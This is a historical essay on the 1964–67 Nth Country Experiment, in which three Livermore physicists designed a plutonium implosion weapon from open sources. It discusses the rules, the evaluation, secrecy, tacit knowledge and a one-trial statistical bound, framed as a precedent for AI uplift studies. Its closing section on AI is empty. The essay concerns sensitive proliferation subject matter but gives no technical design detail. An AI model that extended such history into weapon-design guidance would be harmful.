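# The Nth Country Experiment of 1964–1967 and its use as a precedent for measuring AI uplift

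## Why Livermore ran the experiment, and under what rules

The Nth Country Experiment was a secret American study of how hard it is to design a nuclear weapon without access to nuclear secrets. It ran from May 1964 to April 1967 at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory (LRL), the University of California weapons laboratory at Livermore, now called Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Three young physicists with no weapons experience attempted a design from the open literature. They put in about three person-years of work in total, and the laboratory judged that they had succeeded, although nobody built or exploded a device.

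Researchers studying whether an AI model could help a novice work towards a biological or chemical weapon now face a problem much like LRL's. They have to find out safely how far people can get with a given set of sources. How much they can learn from LRL's experiment depends on its rules, which set what the physicists could read, whom they could ask, and which parts of the job they could skip.

### From the fourth country to the Nth

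By the mid-1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had nuclear weapons, and American officials wanted to know which country would be fourth. In June 1957 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued the first of a roughly annual series of secret estimates on this "fourth country" problem. The National Security Archive (2005), a Washington research group that gets such records declassified, has since published them. The 1957 analysts judged that up to ten countries had the potential to make nuclear weapons on a limited scale, and thought it nearly certain that more countries would have them within a decade.

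France became the fourth country with nuclear weapons when it exploded its first bomb in February 1960. After that, analysts spoke of the "Nth" country rather than the "fourth", to cover however many might come next. The phrase seems to be a little older than the test. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, dates it to the mid-to-late 1950s. A RAND Corporation memorandum with "Nth Country" in its title is dated 15 February 1960, only two days after the French explosion, so the term was almost certainly already in use.

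Much of the discussion was public. The National Planning Association's *The Nth Country Problem And Arms Control* (1960) included a technical report by three scientists. That autumn, in *The Role of Smaller Powers*, the Harvard chemist Paul Doty (1960) used "Nth country" to mean a nation that could get nuclear weapons by its own efforts. Doty counted twenty, including Belgium, Canada, Hungary, India and Australia, and expected at least six more to qualify within ten years.

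President John F. Kennedy made the best-known forecast of how far nuclear weapons might spread. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked whether, after years of failed talks, there was any real hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he kept trying because he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, "and by 1975, 15 or 20". He called such a world "the greatest possible danger and hazard" (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

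Kennedy, who was arguing for a treaty, sounded more alarmed about the spread of nuclear weapons than the government's own analysts. In June 1963 the analysts estimated that these weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years, even though more and more countries would be able to make them. Although a government's desire for a bomb is a political matter, its ability to make one is partly technical, and a weapons laboratory could at least hope to study that.

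The released records contain little about who decided that LRL should run the experiment, or why. The National Security Archive (2025), which has gathered the available records, writes that "more needs to be learned" and can only suppose that Livermore officials thought the exercise useful. The main surviving document is the laboratory's own *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), edited by W. J. Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer. Its chronology begins in April 1964 with the drafting of the ground rules and does not name who proposed the experiment. Burr points out that LRL belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so one British newspaper was wrong to call the experiment an Army project.

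The nearest thing to a stated motive comes from a briefing that Frank and two of the physicists gave to officials, printed in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969). Frank said that after the Second World War many people believed in a secret of the atomic bomb that one country could pass to another "on a few pieces of paper". Most technical people doubted it, because they thought understanding was at least as important as blueprints and much harder to hand over. Everyone knew roughly how the existing nuclear powers had built their weapons, with large laboratories and famous scientists, but nobody had looked closely at the minimum it would take. The work at Livermore began in May 1964, and the question became more pressing that October, when China exploded its first bomb.

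### What the experiment left out

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and a design that makes the material explode. The experiment tested only whether the participants could produce the design.

Designing the weapon is the smaller part of the job, at least in time. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian later published, American analysts estimated that a country would need a few years to a decade to get from a decision to its first crude weapons. Most of that time would probably be spent building and running the plants that make the fissile material. A country with a finished design but no plutonium would therefore still have most of the wait ahead.

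LRL set aside other obstacles too. Frank's list in the briefing includes engineering, fabrication, and the political trouble a country would face under the Test Ban and Nonproliferation Treaties (the second of which did not yet exist when the experiment began). The operating rules dealt with engineering and fabrication through one assumption, that "any material may be fabricated in any shape". The stated purpose was to take fabrication and procurement out of the experiment.

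This large assumption meant that the physicists never had to find a supplier or give up a good idea because no workshop could carry it out. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes that turning a paper design into a bomb requires producing the fissile material, making every part to the right shape and assembling the whole, "all the while not killing yourself in the process". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, adds that the men did not build a weapon in any sense of the word, though the laboratory had never asked them to. Because of the sixth rule, the result provides no evidence of how well a small country's technicians would have coped with the practical work.

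The experimenters did not have to build anything, but they thought a final design on paper was in one way harder to get right than a design for a real test. In a real programme, they could have learned from the construction and changed the design as they went.

### The goal and the sources

A. J. Hudgins, the LRL staff member who served as the physicists' only contact, gave them six rules in a memorandum at the start. The first set out the purpose, which was to find out whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. "Credible" meant that weapons experts would expect the design to work. The design also had to have a "militarily significant yield". As an illustration, Hudgins wrote that building a few of these weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

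Nobody gave the physicists a figure for a militarily significant yield. When officials later asked them whether they had ever had a definition, they quoted that same passage of the memorandum. The scenario is vague, but it does show what kind of threat LRL had in mind. Wellerstein stresses that this was a study of proliferation, not terrorism. A terrorist could do great harm with an explosion far too small to be militarily significant, and might well choose a different design, so the experiment is a poor guide to that danger.

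The experiment required a design that was credible without a real explosion. In 1961, intelligence analysts had accepted that a country could in theory design a weapon without testing it. But they thought it highly unlikely that any country would stockpile untested weapons of its own design, because it could not be sure that they would work.

Hudgins let the experimenters use "any means available" to collect as much unclassified information as they liked. They had to be able to identify every source and put as much of their progress as possible in writing, and they kept their day-to-day notes in classified notebooks. Without these records, nobody could have shown that the three men hadn't picked up the crucial idea from colleagues at the weapons laboratory. When LRL staff ran an experiment on the physicists' behalf, they too had to use only information and techniques from the open literature.

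No rule could keep the physicists from knowing that a bomb was possible. Burr quotes General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, telling Congress in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off". The experimenters counted this knowledge, along with two decades of published physics, among their advantages over the scientists of wartime Los Alamos. Any real Nth country in the 1960s would have had both advantages too, so they do not invalidate the comparison LRL wanted to make.

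### Why work from public sources was secret

The physicists read nothing secret, but whatever they wrote became secret immediately because of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress first passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. The Act created a category called Restricted Data. The government still uses the definition set out in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy.

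Most government secrets become secret when an official decides they should be, but Restricted Data needs no such decision. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that officials call it "born classified" because it belongs to the category from the moment it originates, whether or not the government owns or controls it. A committee of the U.S. Congress later described the category as depending on subject matter alone, "without regard to its source". A physicist who works out from public articles how a nuclear weapon might be made has therefore, in law, created Restricted Data.

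The best-known court case over the doctrine came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* wanted to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Government lawyers replied that public facts could become classifiable once somebody had put them together. The judge blocked publication but did not rule on the "born classified" idea. The Federation of American Scientists still calls the government's power over privately generated information "constitutionally questionable".

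The experiment's fifth operating rule required the physicists to protect their workbooks, and "any elaboration or deduction" from unclassified material, as Livermore protected its other secrets. Each physicist received a Q clearance, the AEC's authorisation for nuclear weapons information, although the experiment depended on their never seeing any. By the time of the briefings, the laboratory could state openly that the experiment had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded, but almost everything else about it was Secret.

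### Written questions, literal answers

Because the law made the work secret, the physicists had to do it inside the LRL fence, among people who knew the answers. An informal committee of weapons experts from the laboratory staff oversaw them. A committee member could reveal whether an idea was right by frowning or looking startled, and Frank called "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" well-known security leaks. To prevent them, the committee kept the experimenters apart from the rest of the laboratory and required all exchanges on the substance of the work to be in writing. Requests went through Hudgins, and Frank coordinated the technical correspondence. The written exchanges also left a complete record of what each side had told the other.

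The physicists quickly saw why a colleague's small talk could matter. When they reviewed stray remarks they had heard at LRL, they noted that each counted as a possible leak only because they knew that the speaker, unlike an outsider, knew about weapons.

The physicists could ask the committee for secretarial work, literature searches, computer calculations and experiments. For technical help, they had to submit a specific request stating the problem, its boundary conditions and the result they wanted. The committee would then get them the best possible response, but it never volunteered anything. Frank admitted that the committee sometimes behaved like the New Englander in an old joke, who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

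The arrangement stopped the experts from steering the design but made the experiment less realistic. Frank's committee knew that it might slow the physicists down and that no real Nth country would treat its own scientists this way. In a national weapons programme, colleagues would point out mistakes. Frank wrote in the summary report that the experimenters missed the "vital feedback process" of explaining and defending their work before a larger group of equally able people with different backgrounds. But each written reply drew on the senior staff and computers of one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, and few small countries could have matched that help. The lack of feedback made the task harder than in a real programme and the quality of the help made it easier, but the rules alone don't show which effect was larger.

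The experiment also depended heavily on the physicists' own conscience, since a fence and a memorandum could not stop them from overhearing colleagues. In July 1966 one of them, Robert Selden, heard a colleague in the next office start to explain a new problem at the blackboard. Selden left when he heard the word "detonation". He later told the colleague about the project and asked for warning next time. The colleague agreed, and said that anyone who had stayed to listen would probably have been disqualified.

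## How the three physicists worked and how the laboratory judged them

David Dobson and David Pipkorn came to LRL as postdoctoral researchers in the spring of 1964 and agreed to spend half their time on the experiment. Robert Selden, an Army officer on a tour of duty at the laboratory, joined them full time in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, in branches of experimental physics far from bomb design. Dobson had studied the radioactive decay of a light nucleus at Berkeley. Pipkorn, who had first trained as an electrical engineer, had studied iron under very high pressure at the University of Illinois. Selden had worked on liquid helium at the University of Wisconsin.

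Before LRL assessed the finished design, Dobson and Selden recorded what they had known at the start, and Frank included their account in the summary report. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics or in hydrodynamics, the physics of moving fluids. He had once seen an exhibit imitating a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. He did know the two basic types of fission bomb: the gun type, which shoots one piece of fissile material into another, and the implosion type, which uses explosives to squeeze the material from all sides. He also knew that bombs had used both uranium and plutonium, but not which isotopes mattered.

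Selden knew even less about bombs. As far as he could remember, he had never heard of implosion, and he knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one. A professor who had been at Los Alamos during the war had taught him a one-semester course in experimental nuclear physics and spent part of one hour reminiscing about the place. The Army had given him a three-hour presentation on what nuclear weapons do to their targets. Pipkorn told Selden that he had no directly relevant experience either.

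LRL seems to have wanted physicists who knew little nuclear physics. In his interview, Selden brought up all the nuclear physics he could think of, and found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew. He understood why only when he got to Livermore and learned about the experiment.

### Choosing the harder bomb

In December 1964 Dobson and Pipkorn decided to design a plutonium implosion weapon, like the Nagasaki bomb, rather than a uranium gun weapon, like the Hiroshima bomb. They thought they had time to develop only one. Their imaginary country's treasury told them it could pay for plutonium or enriched uranium but not both. The two materials would cost about the same to make, but the physicists preferred plutonium because producing it would require mastering reactor technology, which they expected to benefit the country in the long run.

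The gun design looked easier because its technology was familiar, but it would not work with plutonium. Implosion seemed to offer more room for later development, and the implosion bombs of 1945 had given greater yields. The physicists admitted they also found implosion a "more sophisticated, challenging, and hence appealing problem". They later wrote that they could have submitted a uranium gun design much sooner.

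F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two LRL physicists who reviewed the design for the summary report, objected to this reasoning. They wrote that a scientist might well choose the more interesting problem, but a government that wanted a bomb might care more about "quick results". They also doubted that anyone would ask weapon designers to make decisions about the national economy. According to another appendix to the report, a typical plutonium plant would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year to run. Eby and Germain concluded that the physicists might have chosen plutonium implosion for reasons "not completely valid in the context of the study".

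Their objection affects what the experiment measured, because Frank wanted to know the minimum it would take to design a bomb and the physicists passed over the design they thought quicker. Their success is therefore better evidence of what such people can do than of how little time they need.

### Three years instead of one

LRL expected the experiment to last a year, the length of Dobson's and Pipkorn's first appointments. The physicists had a complete early design by December 1965, submitted their final design in September 1966 and finished the full report that December. They were still making small corrections in March 1967.

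The total effort was much smaller than the dates suggest. By the physicists' own account, from May 1964 to the end of 1965 Dobson gave a quarter of his time and Pipkorn half, while Selden worked full time for the last six months of that period. In 1966 Dobson worked half time and Selden full time. That comes to a little over three person-years, about half of it Selden's.

Pipkorn does not appear in the figures for 1966. The National Security Archive says he left the project that year, when he joined the laboratory's regular staff. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) says he quit after a few months and Selden replaced him. The summary report contradicts the museum's account. It says Pipkorn worked half time for about a year and a half, overlapping with Selden, and names him as an author of the design.

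The physicists later described their progress as three phases of understanding. In Phase I they grasped the basic concepts. Scientists writing a public report for the National Planning Association had already reached this level by 1960. In Phase II the physicists quantified those concepts and arrived at the early design. In Phase III, which took up 1966, they could calculate how the implosion and explosion would unfold, and so could judge for themselves whether a design was good.

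The three physicists did not plan to go that far. In the autumn of 1965 they felt they had to complete certain calculations, and they expected to submit a final design in "a month or two". The calculations led them to what they called "a completely new level of understanding", and the work took another year. They wrote that if they had known how long it would take, they would have submitted a Phase II design. LRL would then have judged a much cruder design, made with little more than half the effort.

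The physicists continued to misjudge how long the work would take throughout 1966. "It was incredible how we kept underestimating the time," Selden told audiences afterwards. This was partly because the rules set no deadline and let the physicists decide when they had finished. They also believed that the design had to work the first time, since they saw the test as the end of the experiment rather than a step in development. At one point they tried to save time by not asking the laboratory for something (the released text does not show what), but then spent considerably longer convincing themselves that their own estimates were good enough.

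It is hard to say how much of the three person-years went into the design itself. In the briefing printed by Dobson and colleagues, Frank said that almost half the effort had gone into the final report and other documents. The physicists estimated that the report took about half a person-year, but said they could not simply subtract that time from the total because writing had clarified their ideas.

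### The cost of putting everything in writing

Written-only contact kept the physicists from getting hints but slowed them down. They spent a great deal of time wording their requests and interpreting the replies, and misunderstandings still occurred. The people who answered were senior scientists at the laboratory where the three had just started their careers. In the first year and a half, the physicists were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary", so they put off some requests and never made others.

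They worked separately in that period, so they duplicated some of each other's work. They worked hardest when the committee wanted to see their notebooks. From 1966 Dobson and Selden worked together. They also learned to explain in each request how much they already understood, so that the experts could send a useful answer. The laboratory gave them the results of its computer calculations but not the programs. They told one audience that much of the difficulty lay in finding the right questions to ask.

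### The log of possible leaks

The physicists also logged anything that might have given them an unfair advantage, including the buildings they had entered, the laboratory open houses they had attended and the conversations they had cut short. When a colleague told Dobson that he was now going to learn how nuclear explosives worked, and began to describe what had surprised him about hydrogen bombs, Dobson left as fast as he could. He decided that the leak was not serious because published books made the same point.

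Some of the hints came from the laboratory's own security measures. In the autumn of 1965 a department secretary rushed to collect the notices for a seminar because they had gone out before anyone declassified them. The physicists concluded from the commotion that the material the seminar was about mattered to the laboratory. That December all three went to a lecture for employees' families on the weapons programme. The speaker announced that he would try to say nothing useful to any Nth country that might be listening. They thought he succeeded, although seeing a warhead made them very curious about how anyone could design one.

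Dobson and Selden thought that two events outside the laboratory had influenced their work, though neither involved secrets. In July 1966, Selden met the physicist Richard Feynman at a summer school, where Feynman told stories about safecracking at wartime Los Alamos. The other event mattered more, but declassification reviewers removed its details. It left Selden thinking that he too might become "a successful impostor as a bomb designer", and his new confidence in their grasp of hydrodynamics also encouraged Dobson.

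The two men stated that they had never seen any classified information except what the experiment produced. The log contains many small, slightly embarrassing admissions, which is some reason to believe them. But reviewers cut several entries, including one headed "A possible security leak in the literature", so outsiders cannot check whether the missing entries mattered.

### The test on paper

In April 1967 LRL "tested" the device without building it. The physicists had specified the measurements they would want before and during a real explosion. The laboratory's test group told them to assume the test had taken place and gave them results. On 10 April the committee held a small party, with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". The party celebrated "N = 6", because the physicists' imaginary country would follow China as the sixth nuclear power.

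Eby and Germain's review is less celebratory. They reported that the laboratory's detailed calculations, which used computer codes the physicists did not have, "disagree with both of these numbers". The released text omits which numbers these were and how large the disagreement was. The reviewers noted that the physicists had little firm information about one important property of their own design, and that the result was extremely sensitive to something also missing from the released text. They therefore judged that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". They wrote that another point called for conservatism in predicting the yield, which suggests that they thought the physicists' figure was too high.

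Wellerstein takes these fragments as a sign that the design may not have worked as intended. In 2012 he wrote that he had found nothing in the summary report to suggest that anyone except the physicists expected it to work, and concluded that there was "no evidence that it was a success". His hunch was that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if anything (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). The museum goes further, saying that Eby and Germain had little confidence in the experiment's success. But the criticism in the surviving sentences concerns the predicted size of the explosion. Nothing in them states that there would have been no explosion, or only a trivial one.

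### The evidence that the design would have worked

The reviewers cut the laboratory's formal conclusions, which would presumably settle whether the physicists succeeded. In the preface to the summary report, Frank offers to sum up the experiment in two statements, but the released text breaks off there. The case that they succeeded therefore depends on what people said about the result elsewhere.

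After trial runs at LRL and the RAND Corporation, Dobson and Selden briefed the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, the State Department, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and several military bodies in 1967 and 1968. They finished in the summer of 1968 with briefings for the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They spoke as representatives of their imaginary country's atomic energy commission, in the style of the Huntley-Brinkley Report, a television news programme with two presenters. Frank asked the audiences not to reveal anything secret in their questions, because the laboratory wanted to keep the two men in their "unclassified" state.

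The best evidence released so far is Frank's statement, in his introduction to the briefing, that the experiment's success was an unclassified fact. Frank had edited the laboratory's evaluation, and some of his listeners designed nuclear weapons. Wellerstein did not have this introduction in 2012. The statement counters the claim that only the physicists thought the design would work, but it gives no yield. LRL was also judging its own experiment, and because it had never put a figure on "militarily significant", it could have called a fairly small explosion a success.

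An internal State Department notice, which the National Security Archive published in 2025, supports Frank but adds little to what he said. In it, Robert Fulton, an official who had already heard the briefing at the Atomic Energy Commission, invited colleagues to another on 13 December 1967 and wrote that the three physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". This shows what Fulton took away from the briefing, but nothing suggests that he had checked the physics.

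The only evidence of the yield is Dobson's recollection, which is the weakest evidence of the three. In 2003 he told Oliver Burkeman of the *Guardian* that he and Selden learned the result only after their last presentation at Livermore, when Frank took them aside and said that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on "the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, so the phrase could cover anything from a few kilotons to several tens. Burr, summarising the interviews, described it as "as much explosive force" as the Hiroshima bomb, which is more exact than Dobson's recollection.

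The timing is also a problem, because according to the laboratory's reports, the physicists received the test results in April 1967, more than a year before that last presentation. Perhaps the test group sent back simulated readings without a clear verdict, and Frank supplied the verdict later. Or Dobson, after more than three decades, may have misremembered when the conversation took place.

In *No Experience Necessary*, the other interviewer, Stober (2003), reported that the experiment had shown the three could design "a working atom bomb". According to the museum, which draws on the interviews in that article, Dobson and Selden inferred their success from the faces at the briefings, where civilian officials looked stunned and scientists did not look surprised. The laboratory had taken precautions against giving such cues.

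LRL's experts probably believed the device would have produced a substantial nuclear explosion. It is much less certain that the device would have come close to the yield the physicists predicted, and Eby and Germain's review is evidence against this.

### Could any three physicists have done it?

Someone at the briefings asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done the same, and he in effect said no. The laboratory was strict about which physicists it hired and even stricter about postdoctoral researchers, because it wanted proof that they could do independent research. Frank put the three "in the top quartile" of American physicists with doctorates.

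He had also told his audiences that the three were typical of the physicists LRL hired. New recruits usually arrived with no training in hydrodynamics or in how neutrons spread through a material, and knew little about reactors. The two remarks are compatible, because the laboratory chose from the better graduates. LRL wanted people who knew nothing about weapons and were very good at physics. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) says that LRL picked the men for their ignorance of nuclear physics, but leaves out the second requirement. However, if Frank's estimate was right, a quarter of all American physics PhDs were of the same calibre, so the three were able but not extraordinary.

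The three physicists were novices by the standards of weapons design. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about fifty designers at that level. Such designers can judge how a seemingly minor change will affect a weapon. The experimenters needed only one design that would work, and they had laboratory staff to run experiments and calculations.

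The three physicists were novices only in a narrow sense. They had spent years learning how to read technical papers, estimate unknown quantities and notice when an answer made no sense, and they used those skills every day of the project. Selden did not remain a novice even in the narrow sense. In September 1968, after the laboratory had finally shown him and Dobson its own work, he joined its fission weapon design group, and he later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. Dobson left to teach physics.

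## What the released records show, and what one success proves

LRL wrote four reports on the experiment, and the National Security Archive has been able to publish parts of two. It has not published the physicists' full report, which includes all the physics, or the volume of their written exchanges with the committee. Anyone judging what the experiment proved therefore lacks the best evidence of how much the laboratory's experts helped.

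### Two releases, thirty years apart

According to Burr, the Energy Department released a heavily cut version of the summary report in 1995, after the Archive asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Accounts of the experiment often date the release to 2003, probably because the Archive publicised the report in July of that year, soon after Stober and Burkeman published their interviews.

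The reviewers cut the two conclusions missing from Frank's preface and a third, which drew on the costs of a weapons plant and a plutonium reactor. They also withheld the entire bibliography and most of the design.

In January 2025 the National Security Archive published the last of the four reports, in which Dobson and colleagues described the briefings and what came after them. The released copy belonged to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and most of its pages are blank. There were at least 97 questions from the briefings, but the wording of most is missing. In one that survives, somebody asked what the physicists, knowing what they now knew, would tell their spies to steal, but the answer is missing.

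Nearly all of Selden's epilogue is also still secret. He wrote it in March 1969 to comment on the experiment after almost half a year among Livermore's fission weapon designers. By then he could compare what he had worked out from public sources with what the professionals knew, so the epilogue may be the most useful of the passages that are still secret.

The Archive has appealed the cuts to the 2025 release, arguing that the Energy Department may have withheld information already made public in the summary report. For instance, the summary report gives the physicists' reasons for choosing a plutonium bomb. If the physicists also gave those reasons in the briefing, the reviewers removed them.

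### What the retellings get wrong

With so little to go on, writers have filled in the story, and some mistakes recur. Burr's own 2003 account mentions only two physicists, Dobson and Selden, who gave the briefings and the later interviews. It omits the third, Pipkorn. Nautilus calls the physicists students, although all three had doctorates, and attributes the project to Pentagon officials, although it belonged to a civilian laboratory. It also calls the experiment top-secret, but the laboratory classified its reports as Secret, which is one level lower.

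Officials asked the physicists for a design, which was tested only on paper. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* overstates the task when it says they were asked "to try to build a nuke". The Nuclear Museum understates the result when it writes that the outcome "remains undetermined", which overlooks Frank's statement at the briefings.

The physicists hoped their work would help others assess how hard it would be for a country to acquire nuclear explosives, but they called such an assessment "clearly outside the scope of our part of the Experiment". The Archive's 2025 introduction therefore overstates the result when it says that the experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

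### One success in one trial

One success was enough to answer the question in Hudgins's memorandum, which was only whether the task could be done. It is much weaker evidence of how often comparable people would succeed.

If a fraction *p* of comparable teams would succeed, the chance that a single team succeeds is also *p*. If *p* were below 5%, LRL would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing its team succeed, which is unlikely enough to rule out those values by the usual statistical convention. Any value from 5% to 100% remains possible, so the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is 5%.

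More trials would have narrowed the range quickly at first. If all *n* teams succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is the *p* for which *pⁿ* = 0.05. That bound is 22% for two teams and 55% for five. LRL would have needed 59 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that at least 95% of teams would succeed.

The 95% lower bound on *p* rises from 5% to 22% if we assume beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Under that assumption, one success also raises the average estimate of *p* from one half to two thirds. The increase in the lower bound comes entirely from the assumption.

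The calculation treats the three men as one trial because they produced one design together. It also assumes that they were typical of the teams in question, but LRL had picked unusually able physicists. The result also depended on LRL letting the work continue past the planned year, which ended in May 1965, seven months before the physicists had their first complete design. If LRL had enforced the original limit, it would have recorded no successes in one trial. That result would have been just as uninformative, ruling out only success rates above 95%.

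Even a low success rate could worry a government, because many countries might try. If each of the twenty countries on Doty's 1960 list had set up one such team, and each team had an independent 5% chance of producing a credible design, the probability of at least one success would have been 64%.

The best-known candidate for a second trial is a 1976 term paper by John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb from public sources for a physics course. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise him on the condition that he would give Phillips no secret information. Phillips had far less training than the Livermore physicists and took months rather than years, so his paper seems to make their achievement look easy.

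Phillips's design is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Dyson marked it as a student project and did not have a weapons laboratory run it through its computer codes, as LRL did for the experiment. Unlike the physicists, Phillips kept no log of possible leaks. His case is also famous because it appeared to succeed, and a student who tried and failed would have received a poor mark and no publicity. It would therefore be a mistake to count Phillips as a second success and raise the lower bound to 22%. His paper does suggest that the basic ideas were easy to find by the 1970s, but the Livermore physicists found those ideas early and then worked for about two more years.

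### What the plutonium would have cost

The design would have been a small part of a country's costs. C. R. Henry, who estimated the costs for Frank's summary report, called plutonium production the major expense. He estimated that a reactor and its processing plants would cost $60 million, roughly $600 million in today's money, and that running them would cost $10 million a year, including fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. He based these figures on published prices for power reactors and a document about the American government's plutonium production.

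The country would also need a weapons plant. Henry assumed one with a staff of about 400 that could make five to ten bombs a year, but the released text does not include its price. Together, the two plants would use about 200 times as much labour in a single year as the physicists spent on the whole experiment.

Henry meant the plutonium figure as a minimal example. He did not estimate how long the plants would take to build, and he assumed that the country would buy whatever equipment it could on the world market. But he noted that a country might want a reactor for electricity anyway, which could make the extra cost of a bomb programme much lower. The experiment did not test any of these figures, because its rules gave the physicists free plutonium.

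### The skills that documents leave out

Building a bomb from a paper design takes money and plutonium, and it may also take tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and personal contact and find hard to put in writing. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that making nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle. If they are right, a country cannot get a bomb just by collecting documents, and weapons states could in a sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting the skills die out.

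Some of their evidence comes from wartime Los Alamos. As they recount in the version that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in 1942 that the theoretical problems might need only "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". Within three years of the first plans, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the extra work was practical. Staff had to learn to shape metals correctly and to cast explosives without cracks.

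The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. (One was an Art Hudgins of Livermore, presumably the Hudgins who had been the experimenters' only contact.) The designers described a judgement they could not fully explain. One had tried to write it all down in a secret textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

Their remaining evidence is how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union had a spy's description of the American bomb and still had to work out for itself much of what the Americans had learned. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had searched the literature thoroughly and bought much specialised equipment, but a shortage of skilled people held its programme back.

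Frank had made a similar point in his briefing, that a "purloined set of official blueprints" might convey some basic facts about fission weapons, but not so easily the understanding behind them. Dennis describes a possible real example. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, and they seem to have done little to speed up the Pakistani programme.

In the Nth Country Experiment, three people who had never worked with a weapons designer produced a design that weapons designers accepted. This counts against the idea that nobody can design even a simple bomb without an apprenticeship. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a weaker claim. They acknowledged that most of the designers they interviewed had worked on sophisticated weapons, and that simpler ones might need less of the skill that comes from apprenticeship. They also thought that knowing a bomb was possible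 would make the task easier for newcomers.

The experiment is a poor test of the rest of their argument because LRL had removed so much of the practical work. The rule on fabrication spared the physicists the kind of problem that had required many engineers at Los Alamos. Their experiments and large calculations were carried out by experienced staff who already knew how to run an experiment and notice when a calculation had gone wrong. The results depended on that skill, even though nobody explained it to the physicists.

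LRL judged the experimenters' design without a test explosion. Designers told the two sociologists that their computer codes left out some of the physics, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured yield was "pretty good". They relied on real explosions to correct the codes. In the 1950s, Livermore's first two test devices failed even though its designers had everything Los Alamos had written down. Dennis attributes this partly to inexperience and partly to their wish to do something completely different from Los Alamos. The experimenters were more cautious and chose a type of bomb that had already worked.

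The three men's work fits the sociologists' account quite well. They developed their own judgement by calculating, asking questions and correcting themselves, rather than simply looking up a design. MacKenzie and Spinardi would call this reinvention. The experiment shows that reinventing the paper part of a simple weapon can take as little as three person-years when a great laboratory does the supporting work.

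### Terrorists, materials and secrecy

In a 2003 interview with Stober, Selden called the possibility of a terrorist group making a nuclear weapon "the key question of the time we live in". He thought it was "certainly possible" if the group was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". His opinion deserves attention because he had spent his career in weapons work. But it goes beyond what the experiment showed, since its physicists had free materials, the backing of a patient government and LRL's computers.

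Theodore Taylor, another weapons designer and formerly of Los Alamos, warned in the 1970s that a small group with stolen fissile material could make a crude weapon using ordinary equipment. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that he later put his name to a less alarming assessment. It concluded that terrorists could still make such a weapon, but only with people who knew several quite different fields thoroughly, and that written descriptions would not replace hands-on experience.

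The strongest reason for keeping the experiment's details secret is that they might help terrorists build a bomb. Burr wrote in 2003 that, with Al Qaeda "racing to get the bomb", it was hard to fault the Energy Department's caution, and the Archive took much the same view in 2025. Even public information can be sensitive. Every item in the bibliography was public, but the physicists had spent years finding out which publications were useful. One surviving question from the briefings was whether any document had been "particularly misleading", and the answer would help a new team avoid the same mistake.

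Wellerstein thinks the cuts go too far. He told Gizmodo that it was "rather silly" to black out so much of an experiment whose point was that this kind of secrecy would not stop even a country with only three physicists. He also wants to know whether the experimenters reached their design by the same route as Los Alamos, but the cuts make that impossible to tell. Much of what he wants could probably be released without helping anyone make a bomb. Selden's general reflections on the experiment are a more likely candidate for release than the reading list.

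Burr calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and other defenders of secrecy don't claim that secrecy is the main protection either. The cost estimates support Burr's view for a country that has to make its own material. A terrorist group would more likely try to steal or buy it. In *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn and Wier (2005) criticised officials who believed that terrorists would find the material nearly impossible to obtain, and pointed to Al Qaeda's repeated attempts to buy some.

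The value of keeping weapon designs secret therefore depends on how well governments guard fissile material. A terrorist group without the material can do little with a stolen design. If the group obtains the material, it still needs a design and practical skill, and even a delay of a year or two could give the authorities time to find the material.

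## The experiment as a precedent for measuring AI uplift

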